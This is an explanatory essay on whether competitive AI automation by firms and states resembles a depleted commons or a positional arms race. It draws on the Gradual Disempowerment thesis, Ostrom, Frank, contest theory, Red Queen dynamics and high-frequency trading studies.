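# Positional Arms Races and Commons Depletion: Two Accounts of Competitive AI Automation

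## How sensible choices add up to a result nobody wants

Competitive AI automation happens when organisations hand work and decisions to AI systems partly because their rivals do. A bank lets an AI system approve loans because other banks already answer applicants within minutes. An air force lets an AI system choose targets because it expects the enemy's system to choose faster. Delegation means giving AI systems work or decisions that people used to handle. Each organisation may have good reasons to delegate, but their choices together may still produce a result that none of them would have picked.

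Economics offers two superficially similar accounts of how sensible choices could add up to a result nobody wants. In one, the parties overuse something they share, as fishing crews overuse a fishing ground. In the other, they compete for relative position and their efforts cancel out, as when hostile states each buy weapons to keep up with the other.

### The gradual disempowerment thesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest account of what people might lose through delegation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture a little at a time, without any AI system plotting against them and without the sudden attack or takeover found in most scenarios of AI catastrophe. People steer these institutions openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but the institutions also serve people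 because they cannot run without them. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US economic output and consumer spending about 70%, so businesses need people both as workers and as customers. States need taxpayers, clerks, and soldiers who might refuse an order. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to treat people well. The nearest existing case is the state that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its citizens because it hardly taxes them. Losing influence in one area also leads to losses in others, because a company that has grown rich without workers can spend its money on lobbying the government that might have protected them. Eventually people could no longer command resources or affect outcomes, a condition that Kulveit and colleagues expect to be permanent and possibly fatal.

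Competition accounts for less of this than one might expect. Kulveit and colleagues list four incentives for firms to adopt AI: competitive pressure, the ease of copying AI systems, the lighter regulation they face compared with human workers, and the shrinking incentive to train people for jobs that machines may soon do. For states they list rivalry with other states, administrative efficiency, and control over officials and population. Even a government with no foreign rival would want officials who take no bribes and form no factions. In culture, the main pressures include the appeal of an AI companion with unlimited patience, but not rivalry between firms or states.

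Competition takes away a firm's option not to automate. A firm that finds AI cheap can still keep its staff and accept a lower profit, but it may not survive that decision if its rivals have all automated. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up, perhaps so far that they cannot compete. They expect the same of countries that rely on people for defence, regulation or economic development. Competition therefore matters more to the claim that delegation will be hard to stop than to the claim that it will happen. Both claims are forecasts, which Kulveit and colleagues support with argument and historical analogy rather than measurements of how firms behave under pressure.

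There is also a dispute about where the influence would go. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that much of the existing debate is about a small group of people gaining power through AI, but they think much of the influence could pass to the AI systems themselves. Either way, a bank whose competitors have automated feels the same pressure to do so.

### Costs that fall on someone else

Economists call a side effect of this kind an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of someone's choice that falls on others and that the chooser doesn't take into account. Pollution is the traditional example, and Helbling's *Externalities* uses it to distinguish private cost (the cost to the producer) from social cost (the cost to everyone, including the producer). Suppose each tonne a factory makes earns it $100 in profit and does $130 of harm to the people downwind. The owner keeps producing because each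 tonne is profitable, but each tonne leaves society as a whole $30 poorer.

In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing polluters by the amount of harm they cause. A tax of $130 a tonne would make the factory lose $30 on every tonne it produces, so it would stop. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the parties could also settle the matter themselves. The neighbours could offer the owner $115 a tonne to stop producing, and both sides would be better off. But Helbling notes that this requires clear property rights, cheap bargaining and good information on both sides. A few thousand households downwind of a chimney seldom have any of these.

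Delegation fits the definition of an externality. An insurer that replaces its claims department with an AI system saves the salaries. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, it also slightly weakens the position of people in general, and that harm is spread across the whole population, so almost none of it falls on the insurer. An externality does not require rivals, though, since the factory would pollute just as much if it were the only one in the world.

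In the factory case, the harm goes only from the owner to the neighbours. When everyone is both polluter and neighbour, the standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

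*Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990), presents the prisoner's dilemma with two herders instead of prisoners. They share a meadow that can feed a certain number of animals properly. Each can graze half that number, or as many as he thinks he can sell at a profit. The table shows the profit for each.

| | B grazes half the limit | B grazes all he can |
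|---|---|---|
| **A grazes half the limit** | A 10, B 10 | A −1, B 11 |
| **A grazes all he can** | A 11, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

If B holds back, A earns 11 by overgrazing and 10 by holding back. If B overgrazes, A earns 0 by overgrazing and loses 1 by holding back. Overgrazing is better for A whatever B does, which makes it a dominant strategy in game theory. B faces the same payoffs, so both overgraze and earn nothing, although each would have earned 10 if both had held back.

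A game is a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the exact numbers, if each player ranks the four outcomes in this order from best to worst: cheating alone, restraint by both, cheating by both, and restraint alone. Neither player needs to be spiteful or even to know what the other wants, because knowing their own payoffs is enough to settle the choice.

The model assumes that the players cannot make a binding agreement and play only once. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, an American research organisation, had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not cheat every time. The mathematician John Nash correctly replied that this did not change the logic of a single round, but firms and states mostly meet more than once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in repeated play, a player can punish or reward the other player's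 earlier moves.

### A stock that regrows

The meadow is an example of a common-pool resource. In the second chapter of her book, *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, Ostrom defines this as a natural or man-made resource so large that keeping users out is costly, though not impossible. A second condition is that whatever one user takes, such as a fish, is no longer available to the others. A weather forecast meets only the first condition, because it is hard to keep people from hearing it but listening does not use it up. Fishing grounds, groundwater basins and irrigation canals meet both, and Ostrom's list also includes parking garages and mainframe computers.

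Garrett Hardin made the best-known argument about such resources in a 1968 article in *Science* that made the phrase "tragedy of the commons" famous. A herder who adds an animal to an open pasture receives the whole benefit of that animal and bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing. Every herder therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. H. Scott Gordon had made the same argument about fisheries in 1954, observing that a fish left in the sea is worth nothing to a fisherman who cannot count on finding it there tomorrow.

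To see how depletion works, it helps to keep the stock (the fish in the water) apart from the flow (the fish that crews take out each year). A renewable resource lasts, Ostrom writes, as long as average withdrawal does not exceed average replenishment. Take a fishing ground that can hold at most 100 tonnes of fish. Call the present stock S, and let it regrow each year by

0.4 × S × (1 − S/100) tonnes.

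The fish stock regrows slowly when it is small, because there are few fish to breed, and when it is nearly full, because there is little room or food left. Regrowth is fastest when the stock is at half its maximum size (S = 50) and reaches 0.4 × 50 × 0.5 = 10 tonnes a year.

If two boats take 5 tonnes each a year, the stock stays at 50 tonnes indefinitely. If they take 6 tonnes each, they remove 12 tonnes a year. The stock never regrows by that much, whatever its size, so the fish must eventually run out. After one year the stock has fallen only to 48 tonnes, and annual regrowth only from 10 tonnes to 9.98. After ten years the stock is down to about 24 tonnes. In the fourteenth year the boats take the last of the fish and fall short of 12 tonnes. Together they have landed about 165 tonnes. If they had stayed at 5 tonnes each, they would have passed that total in the seventeenth year, with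 50 tonnes still in the water.

A depleted stock also supports a smaller catch. At S = 20 the annual regrowth is only 6.4 tonnes, so the catch of 5 tonnes per boat that did no harm at S = 50 now shrinks the stock further. The boats would have to cut their catch to 3.2 tonnes each just to stop the decline. But the damage is reversible as long as some fish remain. If both boats stay in harbour, the stock climbs from 20 to above 50 in four years.

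Catching a sixth tonne creates an externality, because the boat that catches it keeps the whole tonne while the loss falls on a stock that both boats depend on. A single owner of the whole ground would bear the entire loss and have every reason to stop at 10 tonnes a year.

Ostrom thought this model useful but also dangerous. By 1990 writers had found tragedies of the commons in urban crime, the organisation of the Mormon Church and the US Congress's inability to stop overspending. She objected that people point to one or two similarities between a real situation and the model, then assume the rest, including that everyone involved is helpless. Unlike prisoners, who cannot change the district attorney's rules, herders and fishing crews can often change theirs, and some communities have kept a shared resource going for very long periods under their own arrangements. AI delegation is an obvious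 candidate for the next loose comparison, which raises the question of what shared resource it would deplete.

### Two armies

Suppose two hostile states each have an army of 100,000, and the safety of each depends on how its army compares with the other's. If one doubles its army, it gains a two-to-one advantage. If both double, the ratio is still one to one, but each pays for twice as many soldiers. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) describes this outcome, in which both sides spend more on arms at the expense of their citizens' consumption and neither becomes more secure. Frank calls goods such as arms positional because their value depends mainly on how much one has compared with others.

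These payoffs rank in the same order as the herders'. Arming alone is best, then restraint by both, then arming by both, and restraint alone is worst. An arms race and an overgrazed meadow are therefore both prisoner's dilemmas, so showing that AI delegation has the same form does not show which of the two it resembles. They differ in how the harm reaches the other party, since the second boat suffers because there are fewer fish, while the second state suffers because it now ranks lower, even though nothing has run out. If both states halved their armies, each would immediately be as safe as before at half the expense, without waiting for anything to grow back.

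*Gradual Disempowerment* lends some support to both accounts of delegation. Kulveit and colleagues fear losing human influence over shared institutions, which sounds like a stock that each act of delegation depletes a little. But their explanation of why a country can hardly hold back alone is about relative position. If it did, the most powerful economies might belong to the states whose people have the least say.

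The right remedy depends on whether the competition is more like a fishery or an arms race. In a fishery, the first step is to find out how much the users can take in total without shrinking the stock, and the next is to divide that amount among them. In an arms race, many different levels would work as long as the rivals stay even, so an agreement depends on matching limits and a way for each side to check the other, not on finding a safe total. A state that cuts alone mostly weakens itself. A regulator who mistook a race among banks for a fishery might spend years estimating how much delegation the economy can bear, when the banks might have accepted almost any limit that also bound their competitors. The opposite mistake could do more harm, because rivals who see only a race may be content to match each other while they exhaust the resource, as the two boats that took 6 tonnes each did.

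## What makes a competition positional

The example of the two armies doesn't define relative position precisely enough to distinguish an arms race from a fishery. Frank credits Fred Hirsch with coining the terms "positional" and "nonpositional" goods in 1976. Hardly any goods are purely one or the other. People care about how big their house is and how it compares with their neighbours' houses, so the useful question is which concern matters more.

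Frank describes two hypothetical choices. The first is between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 square feet and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. The second is between four weeks of holiday a year where everyone else gets six and two weeks where everyone else gets one. Most people say they would take the four weeks, even though everyone else gets more. Housing is therefore a positional good and holiday time a nonpositional one.

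Safety also seems nonpositional. In *Robert Frank's Reply*, part of a 2010 exchange of blog posts with the economist David Friedman, Frank describes two jobs. In the first, the yearly risk of death is 2 in 10,000, while other workers face 1 in 10,000. In the second, the risk is 5 in 10,000, while other workers face 10 in 10,000. He reports that almost everyone prefers the first job, which has the lower risk even though it is more dangerous than other workers' jobs.

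Surveys mostly agree on which things people treat as positional. The economist Robin Hanson collected four such surveys in a 2009 blog post, *Mea Culpa*. A random sample of Swedes treated income and cars as highly positional, but not leisure or car safety. Solnick and Hemenway found health and safety among the least positional concerns, and physical attractiveness and intelligence among the most. The line is blurred, though, since Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman found that relative standing matters a good deal even for holidays and insurance. All this evidence comes from individuals, not firms or states, choosing between imaginary worlds.

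A positional externality is the harm to others when one party's standing rises relative to theirs. In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, Frank (2004) takes the concept from his 1991 work and illustrates it with job interviews. When some candidates start wearing expensive tailored suits, the others become less likely to impress. The others then buy better suits too, and everyone's chance of getting the job returns to what it was. The old suits still keep out the cold as well as ever, and they have lost value only because other candidates' suits improved.

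### What the rivals give up

Relative position matters in many parts of life, but according to Frank it leads to an arms race only when it matters more for what people compete over than for what they sacrifice to compete. For the two armies, the sacrifice is citizens' consumption. A country that falls behind its neighbour in weapons can lose its independence, whereas falling behind in consumption may only be galling.

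Frank concludes that there would be no arms race if countries cared equally about their relative standing in arms and in consumption. A numerical example shows why. Suppose that, relative standing aside, a unit of spending is worth 2 points more to a state as consumption than as arms. If the state moves that unit to arms, it gains 5 points from getting ahead of its rival in arms and loses 1 point from falling behind in consumption. A state that moves alone therefore gains 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 points. If the rival does the same, their relative standing returns to where it started and each state is 2 points worse off. But if a state also lost 5 points from falling behind in consumption, moving alone would leave it 2 points worse off, so it would not move.

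Delegation fits the condition less neatly than arms do, because it often saves money. A bank that lets an AI system approve loans spends less on salaries. It may give up a loan officer's second look at an odd application, or the ability to take the work back if the system fails. An air force may give up the minute in which a person could have called off a strike. These safeguards resemble safety at work. A bank wants its own loans repaid whether or not other banks' loans are, so its rank in careful lending matters little. Speed is different, since an answer within ten minutes is fast only if other banks take longer. On this reasoning, banks would race to delegate and sacrifice too much care, although nobody has measured how positional speed and care are for banks.

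The reasoning fails if customers choose a bank for its human staff. Banks then compete on care as well, which weakens the race. The reasoning also fails if the AI system judges loans better than the loan officers did, because the bank then sacrifices nothing it values.

The loss of human influence over the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues fear, is harder to classify as positional because almost none of it falls on the firms that delegate. If all insurers replace their claims departments with AI, they may have no regrets and little reason to welcome a limit that bound all of them. They are in a positional race only if they themselves end up worse off once everyone has delegated.

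### A prize divided by effort

Economists model rivalry of this kind as a contest. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, traces the model to Gordon Tullock and Anne Krueger, who studied rent-seeking, meaning effort that goes into capturing wealth rather than creating it. Lobbying for a monopoly is an example. Each of n rivals spends some amount x, and X is the total that all of them spend. A prize worth V goes to the rivals in proportion to their spending, so each of them ends up with

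(x/X) × V − x.

The fraction x/X can be a share of the prize, as when several firms divide a market, or the probability of winning all of it, as when they compete for a single contract.

Spending a little more raises a rival's share, but by less and less. An extra dollar brings in V × (X − x)/X² dollars, and it pays to go on until that figure has fallen to one dollar. If all rivals spend the same amount, X equals nx, and solving for x gives

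x = V(n − 1)/n².

When two rivals compete for a prize of 100, each spends 25, receives half the prize and nets 25. The table shows what happens if one or both spend half as much.

| | B spends 25 | B spends 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends 25** | A 25, B 25 | A 41.7, B 20.8 |
| **A spends 12.5** | A 20.8, B 41.7 | A 37.5, B 37.5 |

If both halve their spending, each still gets 50 and keeps 12.5 more of it. If A halves its spending alone, its share drops to a third, and B gains more than A saves. The pair would do best by spending nothing and taking 50 each, but that outcome is the hardest to keep because either of them could then win the whole prize by spending a single cent.

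More rivals waste more of the prize.

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Each of ten rivals spends less than each of two, yet together they use up 90 of the 100 they are fighting over.

Equal rivals would all gain from a ban on the contest, but unequal rivals might not. Corchón shows this for two rivals who would split the prize evenly if there were no contest. In that case, a rival who values the prize more than about 2.4 times as highly as the other does better with the contest. Suppose A values the prize at 300 and B values it at 100. In the contest, A spends 56.25, B spends 18.75, and A wins three-quarters of the prize and nets 168.75. An even split would give A only 150. But if both halve their spending, the shares stay the same, A nets 196.9, and B nets 15.6 instead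 of 6.25. So a rival who would lose from a ban may still gain if both sides cut their spending by the same proportion.

How much rivals spend is less certain than the formula suggests. In *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022) try to explain why participants in laboratory contests tend to spend more than the model implies, while lobbyists often spend very little on very valuable prizes. They propose that each additional unit of a prize is worth less to the winner than the one before, so people spend more relative to the prize when it is small than when it is large. If they are right, the 90 out of 100 in the table is a poor guide to how much rival banks or armies would waste, although an equal cut in spending would still leave every rival's share unchanged.

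### Is a race only a commons under another name?

There is a serious objection to treating races and commons as different things, which is that economists often write both with the same formula. Heintzelman, Salant and Schott (2008), in *Putting Free-Riding to Work*, describe a fishery in which each crew puts in effort x at a cost of c per unit, and the total catch F(X) depends on everyone's effort together. A crew working for itself earns

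(x/X) × F(X) − c × x.

If F(X) is always equal to V, however hard anyone works, and c is 1, this is the contest.

The resemblance extends beyond fishing. Heintzelman and colleagues report that Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, showed that competing for a patent can be the same game as lobbying for a prize that grows with the total spent. Conversely, Ewerhart, in *Contest success functions*, reinterprets the contest as a common-pool resource problem. Cornes and Hartley (2000), in *Joint Production Games and Share Functions*, place open-access resources in a wider family of games that includes public goods and competition among a few large firms. In each of these games, a player's payoff depends only on the player's own choice and the sum of everyone's choices.

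The objection correctly explains why people put in too much effort. In both a fishery and a contest, part of what a party gains from extra effort comes out of the others' share, and the party ignores their loss. But the value of F(X) still matters in practice.

In a simple example, two boats fish the same ground and get in each other's way. Each trip costs $800 and brings in $3,200, minus $100 for every trip the two boats make that season. Without coordination, each boat makes eight trips and earns $6,400. They would do best with six trips each, which would earn each boat $7,200. Unlike the two contestants, they would be worse off if they stopped altogether, because a boat that stays in harbour catches nothing.

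Equal sharing among all competitors can therefore work perfectly in a contest but badly in a fishery. In some Japanese fisheries, crews from several vessels pool their catch and divide the revenue equally, regardless of how much each contributed. A 1988 census counted 147 such groups. Pooling tempts everyone to slack, which Heintzelman and colleagues argue is useful because it offsets the temptation to overfish. If the two contestants agreed to split their prize equally whatever they spent, neither would spend anything, and each would keep 50, the best they can do. If the two boats pooled everything, they would make only four trips each and earn $6,400, no more than when they competed. Heintzelman and colleagues therefore recommend several competing groups for a fishery and a single group for a fixed prize.

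The other difference is whether damage carries over from one period to the next. In the formula, an extra trip causes crowding within one season, and the next season starts afresh. The fish stock described earlier does carry damage forward. A contest with a fixed prize does not, so if two rivals spend 25 each this year, next year's prize is still 100. Despite the objection, then, a positional competition still differs from a commons in having a fixed total to compete for and no stock that carries damage forward.

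Many real competitions fall between the two. In a patent race, firms partly duplicate each other's research, but the best of many ideas tends to be better than the best of a few. If an idea is equally likely to be worth anything from nothing to $100 million, a single idea is worth $50 million on average, the best of four $80 million and the best of nine $90 million. Corchón notes that a government might stop a fight over monopoly rights but subsidise a research contest. Delegation by banks is probably also mixed, because a quick answer has some value to a borrower even when every bank gives one.

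### Tests for telling them apart

A competition is positional if the total at stake stays the same when everyone cuts back equally. The contestants' prize stays at 100 whatever they spend, but when both boats in the fishery go from eight trips to six, their joint catch falls from $25,600 to $24,000. Shares don't distinguish the two cases, because an equal cut leaves them unchanged in both, and each boat still lands half the catch.

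| | Overused fishery | Contest for a fixed prize |
|---|---|---|
| Shares after an equal cut | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Total after an equal cut | Smaller at first, often larger once the stock recovers | Unchanged |
| Harm after everyone stops | Lasts until the stock regrows | Ends at once |
| A rival's gain when the resource is plentiful | Costs the others almost nothing | Costs the others as much as before |
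| Effect of a single owner | Overuse ends | Spending ends |

Suppose all banks agreed to wait a day before answering loan applications. If each bank kept its share of the borrowers and the number of loans hardly changed, their competition on speed was mainly positional. If many borrowers decided not to borrow at all, speed had been creating business as well as moving it between banks.

Harm that outlasts the activity is evidence of a depleted commons only if it affects a shared resource. A bank that has dismissed its loan officers can't get them back the day after an agreement, but that loss is the bank's own. If all the banks recruited from the same pool of experienced officers and none of them trained beginners any more, the pool would keep shrinking as officers retired, and even a bank that had kept its own staff would eventually suffer.

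A useful test of whether a competition is positional is whether abundance would ease it, since abundance relieves a shortage but doesn't change anyone's rank. If a fishing ground holds far more fish than the boats can carry, another boat does no noticeable harm. But a state whose neighbour doubles its army is in more danger no matter how much steel is available. Similarly, more computer chips would help banks that were outbidding one another for computing power, but not a bank that was losing borrowers to a faster rival. A larger prize makes a contest more wasteful, because if the prize V rises from 100 to 200, each of two rivals spends 50 instead of 25.

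Asking whether the harm would vanish under a monopoly does not distinguish a positional competition from a commons problem, because it would vanish in both. A sole owner of the fishing ground stops at the catch the stock can sustain, and a sole contestant already has the prize, so the formula gives spending of zero when n is 1. The test does distinguish both from the polluting factory, which does harm even without rivals. Finding that a monopoly bank would delegate less would therefore show that competition matters, but not whether it works like a fishery or an arms race.

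### Whether positional harm justifies policy

If rivals' efforts cancel out, a government could apparently make all of them better off by limiting those efforts. Frank's 2004 lecture defends this idea against libertarian critics by starting from a principle they accept, John Stuart Mill's view that the state may restrict freedom only to prevent harm to others. He argues that the harm from such competition is often more than hurt feelings. Good American schools tend to be in neighbourhoods with expensive houses, so a family that doesn't keep up with what others spend on housing sends its children to a worse school.

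His evidence includes a comparison of 181 US school districts in 2000, where the median house price averaged just under $125,000. He measured inequality by dividing the earnings of a family at the 95th percentile by those of the median family. Districts where this ratio was one point higher had a median house price about $38,000 higher. The comparison accounted for median income, the share of retired people and school spending, but not for distance from a large city, so some of the effect may come from location rather than rivalry.

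Frank accepts that harm isn't enough to justify a ban. If some people would pay $1,000 in total to wear purple shirts and others would pay $2,000 never to see one, a government should still allow the shirts, because the freedom to choose one's clothes is worth more than any one shirt, and people can get used to purple in a way they can't get used to a bad school. Even where people can't adapt, he prefers a tax to a ban, since those who care most about spending can pay the tax and carry on. *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (Frank, 2008) proposes a progressive consumption tax modelled on pollution charges.

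Friedman agrees that people care about status but rejects most of what Frank builds on it. In *Robert Frank, Status, and Income Redistribution*, Friedman points out that people compare themselves with those near them, which is a weak reason for national redistribution from rich to poor. Where status is local, private bargains can put a price on it. *My Response to Robert Frank's Reply* gives the example of a developer who builds large and small houses side by side. Buyers of the large houses pay extra for having higher status than their neighbours, and buyers of the small ones get a discount for accepting lower status.

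Friedman's more important objection is that Frank treats resources as fixed when they are merely finite. In *My Response to Robert Frank's*, he imagines a society that gains a million rich people, each of whom produces as much value as they earn. They bring in better doctors for themselves. A patient who used to get the best care now gets the second best, but it is the same care as before. Friedman is right that ranking the doctors doesn't show whether the total is fixed. He also grants that some totals are fixed, as in the competition for mates.

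Both critics accused Frank of applying his theory selectively. In *Following Arguments Where They Lead*, Friedman recalls asking Frank whether he would tax schooling instead of subsidising it, if a good school is good only by comparison, and getting no answer. In *Against Makeup?*, Hanson asked whether people who wanted to tax positional spending would also tax sport and beauty products. When Frank shifted his case from status to the concrete costs of inequality and the need for social stability, Hanson declared in *Frank Folds* that Frank had given up the argument. Hanson's conclusion goes too far, because places at a good school that go to the highest bidders are positional whether or not anyone feels envy. But the charge of selectiveness has force, because schooling gives people knowledge as well as rank, and Frank would have to show how much of each before recommending a tax or a subsidy.

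Envy is not at issue when the rivals are firms or states, because a bank that loses borrowers loses money and a state that falls behind in arms may lose territory. Friedman's private solution also looks weaker for hostile states, which have no developer to charge one and compensate the other. Another objection still applies. *Positional goods*, a 2009 blog post, warns that people who can no longer compete for status through income may turn to something less productive, since earning money at least creates wealth. Similarly, banks barred from competing on speed could compete by lending to people who can't repay, and the limit on speed might then do more harm than the race did.

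## Red Queen competition: how a race for position unfolds over time

In the contest model, rivals decide once how much to spend. Real rivals compete year after year, and an improvement that put one of them ahead last year may be needed this year just to keep up. The Red Queen effect is this need to keep improving just to hold one's place, because rivals improve too. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that it takes constant running to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the name in 1973 to explain a puzzle in the fossil record.

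### Why old species are no safer than young ones

Van Valen set out to show that groups of organisms become more likely to die out as they age, but he found that age made no difference, according to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2017). He used the lifespans of 25,000 groups of related organisms, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. He plotted how many groups of each kind had reached each age, using a logarithmic scale. The curves would have flattened if older groups were safer and steepened if they were in more danger. Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) reports that most were close to straight lines, so about the same fraction of the remaining groups died out in each period.

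Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, writes the pattern as

N(t) = N₀ × e^(−δt).

Here N₀ is the number of species at the start, N(t) is the number left after t million years, and δ is the constant extinction rate. Half the species are gone after 0.693/δ million years. If δ is 0.07, 1,000 species fall to about 500 after ten million years, 250 after twenty million and 125 after thirty million. A species that has already lasted thirty million years is as likely to disappear in the next ten million as one that has just evolved.

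This is odd, because natural selection adapts species to their surroundings, which should make them safer. Yet Solé cites evidence that modern mammal species are as likely to die out as their ancestors were 200 million years ago. Van Valen's explanation was that a species' surroundings keep getting worse, because they consist largely of other species that are adapting too. A gazelle may outrun all its ancestors and still be no safer if cheetahs have also become faster.

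Van Valen also thought that these gains and losses cancel out. *Energy and Evolution* gives the example of sunlight in a forest. Light that one plant uses is unavailable to any other, so one species gains at the expense of the rest, as rivals do when they compete for a fixed prize. The hypothesis still allows for progress, as Occam's Typewriter points out, since species can keep getting better at what they do without getting any safer.

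The straight lines don't prove the explanation, because random disasters unrelated to other species could also produce them. A competing theory, the Court Jester model, holds that species evolve and die out mainly in response to unpredictable physical changes, such as shifts in climate. Solé describes a compromise in which rivalry dominates over short periods and physical change over long ones. The law of constant extinction is also in doubt. Nautilus reports that researchers at the University of Zurich refuted it for sharks and rays, using 20,000 fossils from the past 145 million years. Van Valen conceded little to early critics, accepting in *Taxonomic survivorship curves* only that he had been slightly too lenient about poor data. Because the biological theory is disputed, the case for a Red Queen effect among firms has to rest on evidence about firms.

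### Illinois banks

Barnett and Hansen (1996), in *The Red Queen in organizational evolution*, looked for such evidence among banks in Illinois. They start from the idea that an organisation under competitive pressure searches for ways to perform better. If the search succeeds, the organisation learns from it and becomes a stronger competitor. This puts more pressure on its rivals, so they search and learn too. The first organisation then has to search again, and the cycle can continue without anyone intending an arms race.

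If the theory is right, the competition a bank faced in the past should affect its chance of surviving now. Barnett and Hansen estimated banks' failure rates with models that separated recent competition from competition long ago. The estimates supported the theory, including its predictions about when past competition helps and when it hurts.

Recent competition made banks more likely to survive, but competition in the distant past made them less likely to. Barnett and Hansen attribute the latter effect to a "competency trap", in which an organisation keeps relying on skills that suited earlier conditions. Competition also hurt banks that had faced many different generations of rivals, presumably because what works against one kind of rival may not work against the next.

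Failure rates show which banks survived, but not what their staff learned. A bank that survived intense competition may simply have been strong from the start. Still, the results suggest that a bank that reorganises itself around fast AI lending may do well against today's rivals but badly once borrowers want something other than speed.

### Learning and selection

An industry can speed up because its members learn or because the slow ones disappear. Suppose ten banks take one, two, three and so on up to ten days to answer a loan application, an average of 5.5 days. If each bank learns to answer in half the time, the average falls to 2.75 days and the ranking stays the same. If the five slowest banks close instead, the average falls to three days, although no bank has become faster. The bank that takes five days was fifth of ten and is now last.

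Selection alone eventually stops making answers faster, because once only the one-day bank is left, there are no slower banks to close. For the race to keep escalating, banks must also learn, or new firms must arrive with better methods.

Learning is the easier pressure to manage for a bank that wants people to keep making its loan decisions. Its managers can see what rivals do and decide whether to follow. They can also look for cheaper ways to use human judgement, such as sending only unusual applications to a loan officer. If that works, rivals may copy it, so human oversight can spread just as delegation can. But managers copy what they can see, and they can see a rival's speed at once, while its bad loans may take years to come to light.

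Under selection, managers' beliefs no longer matter. If the banks that keep loan officers go out of business, human oversight declines even though no one was persuaded to give it up. Good evidence that human review pays for itself could change which practices managers copy, but it can't save a bank where review costs more than it's worth.

However, selection removes whole organisations, not single practices, so a bank with unusually cheap deposits might be able to afford its loan officers indefinitely. Selection could even favour careful banks if their rivals' loans go bad soon enough. A careful bank with $10 million in reserves that loses $2 million a year to faster competitors can last five years. It would outlive those competitors if a recession ruined them in the fourth year, but it would already have failed if the recession came in the eighth.

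### Escalation without depletion

A race for a prize that is renewed every year can go on indefinitely, whereas overfishing stops when the fish run out. The size of the prize limits what rivals are willing to spend, but the standard they have to meet can keep rising. Banks can cut the time they take to answer loan applicants from a week to a day, then to an hour and then a minute, paying for each step and keeping the same share of borrowers. Even a physical limit may not end the race. No signal can travel faster than light, but a firm can still win by getting a billionth of a second closer to that limit than its rivals.

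With no stock to deplete, competitors also get less warning. Fishing crews can notice their catch per trip falling. Banks in a race may see steady market shares and satisfied customers, and higher spending on technology may be the only sign of the rivalry.

The waste ends as soon as the rivals stop, but returning to the old way of working gets harder the longer the race has lasted. Suppose a bank has 20 loan officers who each handle 10 applications a day, or 200 in all, and it delegates their work to an AI system. In the first year, the officers still work there and could take over if the system failed. Five years later, they have left, and quick answers have attracted so many applicants that the bank receives 5,000 applications a day. It would now need 500 officers to handle them by hand.

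### High-frequency trading

Financial markets have already been through an automation race, and economists have measured it closely. In the 1990s, people still handled most trades. Now almost all trading in the major markets is electronic, and high-frequency trading firms' computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second.

Suppose a trading firm is offering to sell a share for £10.00 when a related price jumps in Chicago. Every computer that follows both markets can work out that the share is now worth £10.02. The firm tries to withdraw its offer while its rivals try to buy at the old price, and whoever's message reaches the exchange first wins. Economists call this latency arbitrage because the profit depends on delay (latency), not on knowing anything the others don't.

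Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race on exchanges processing messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so that somebody comes first even if everyone is equally fast. If news makes a firm's offer out of date, and that firm and four equally fast rivals react, the firm will be too late to withdraw the offer four times out of five. Firms that make offers cover these losses by leaving a slightly wider gap between their buying and selling prices, which other investors pay for. Budish and colleagues found that competition had raised the speed needed to catch these trading opportunities without making them smaller or less frequent, as one would expect of a race for a fixed prize. They valued one of these trades, between futures on the S&P 500 share index and a fund that tracks the same index, at about $75 million a year.

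To win such races, firms have paid for microwave links between cities, undersea cables, specialised hardware and rooftop space at exchanges. They used to measure their speed in thousandths of a second, and now measure it in millionths and even billionths.

The total money at stake was hard to measure because ordinary market data omit failed orders, and so omit the losers. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained the full record of messages to and from the London Stock Exchange, about 2.2 billion of them, covering the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two traders went after the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and one failed, and the messages arrived too close together for the second to be a reaction to the first.

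| What Aquilina and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day for each of the 100 largest companies' shares | 537, or about one a minute |
| Winner's lead over the first loser | Median 46 millionths of a second, most often 5 to 10 |
| Total time per share spent in races | 0.043 seconds a day |
| Part of trading volume that took place in races | 22% |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |
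| Average value of a race | About £2 |
| Yearly value of all such races in the world's stock markets | About $5 billion |

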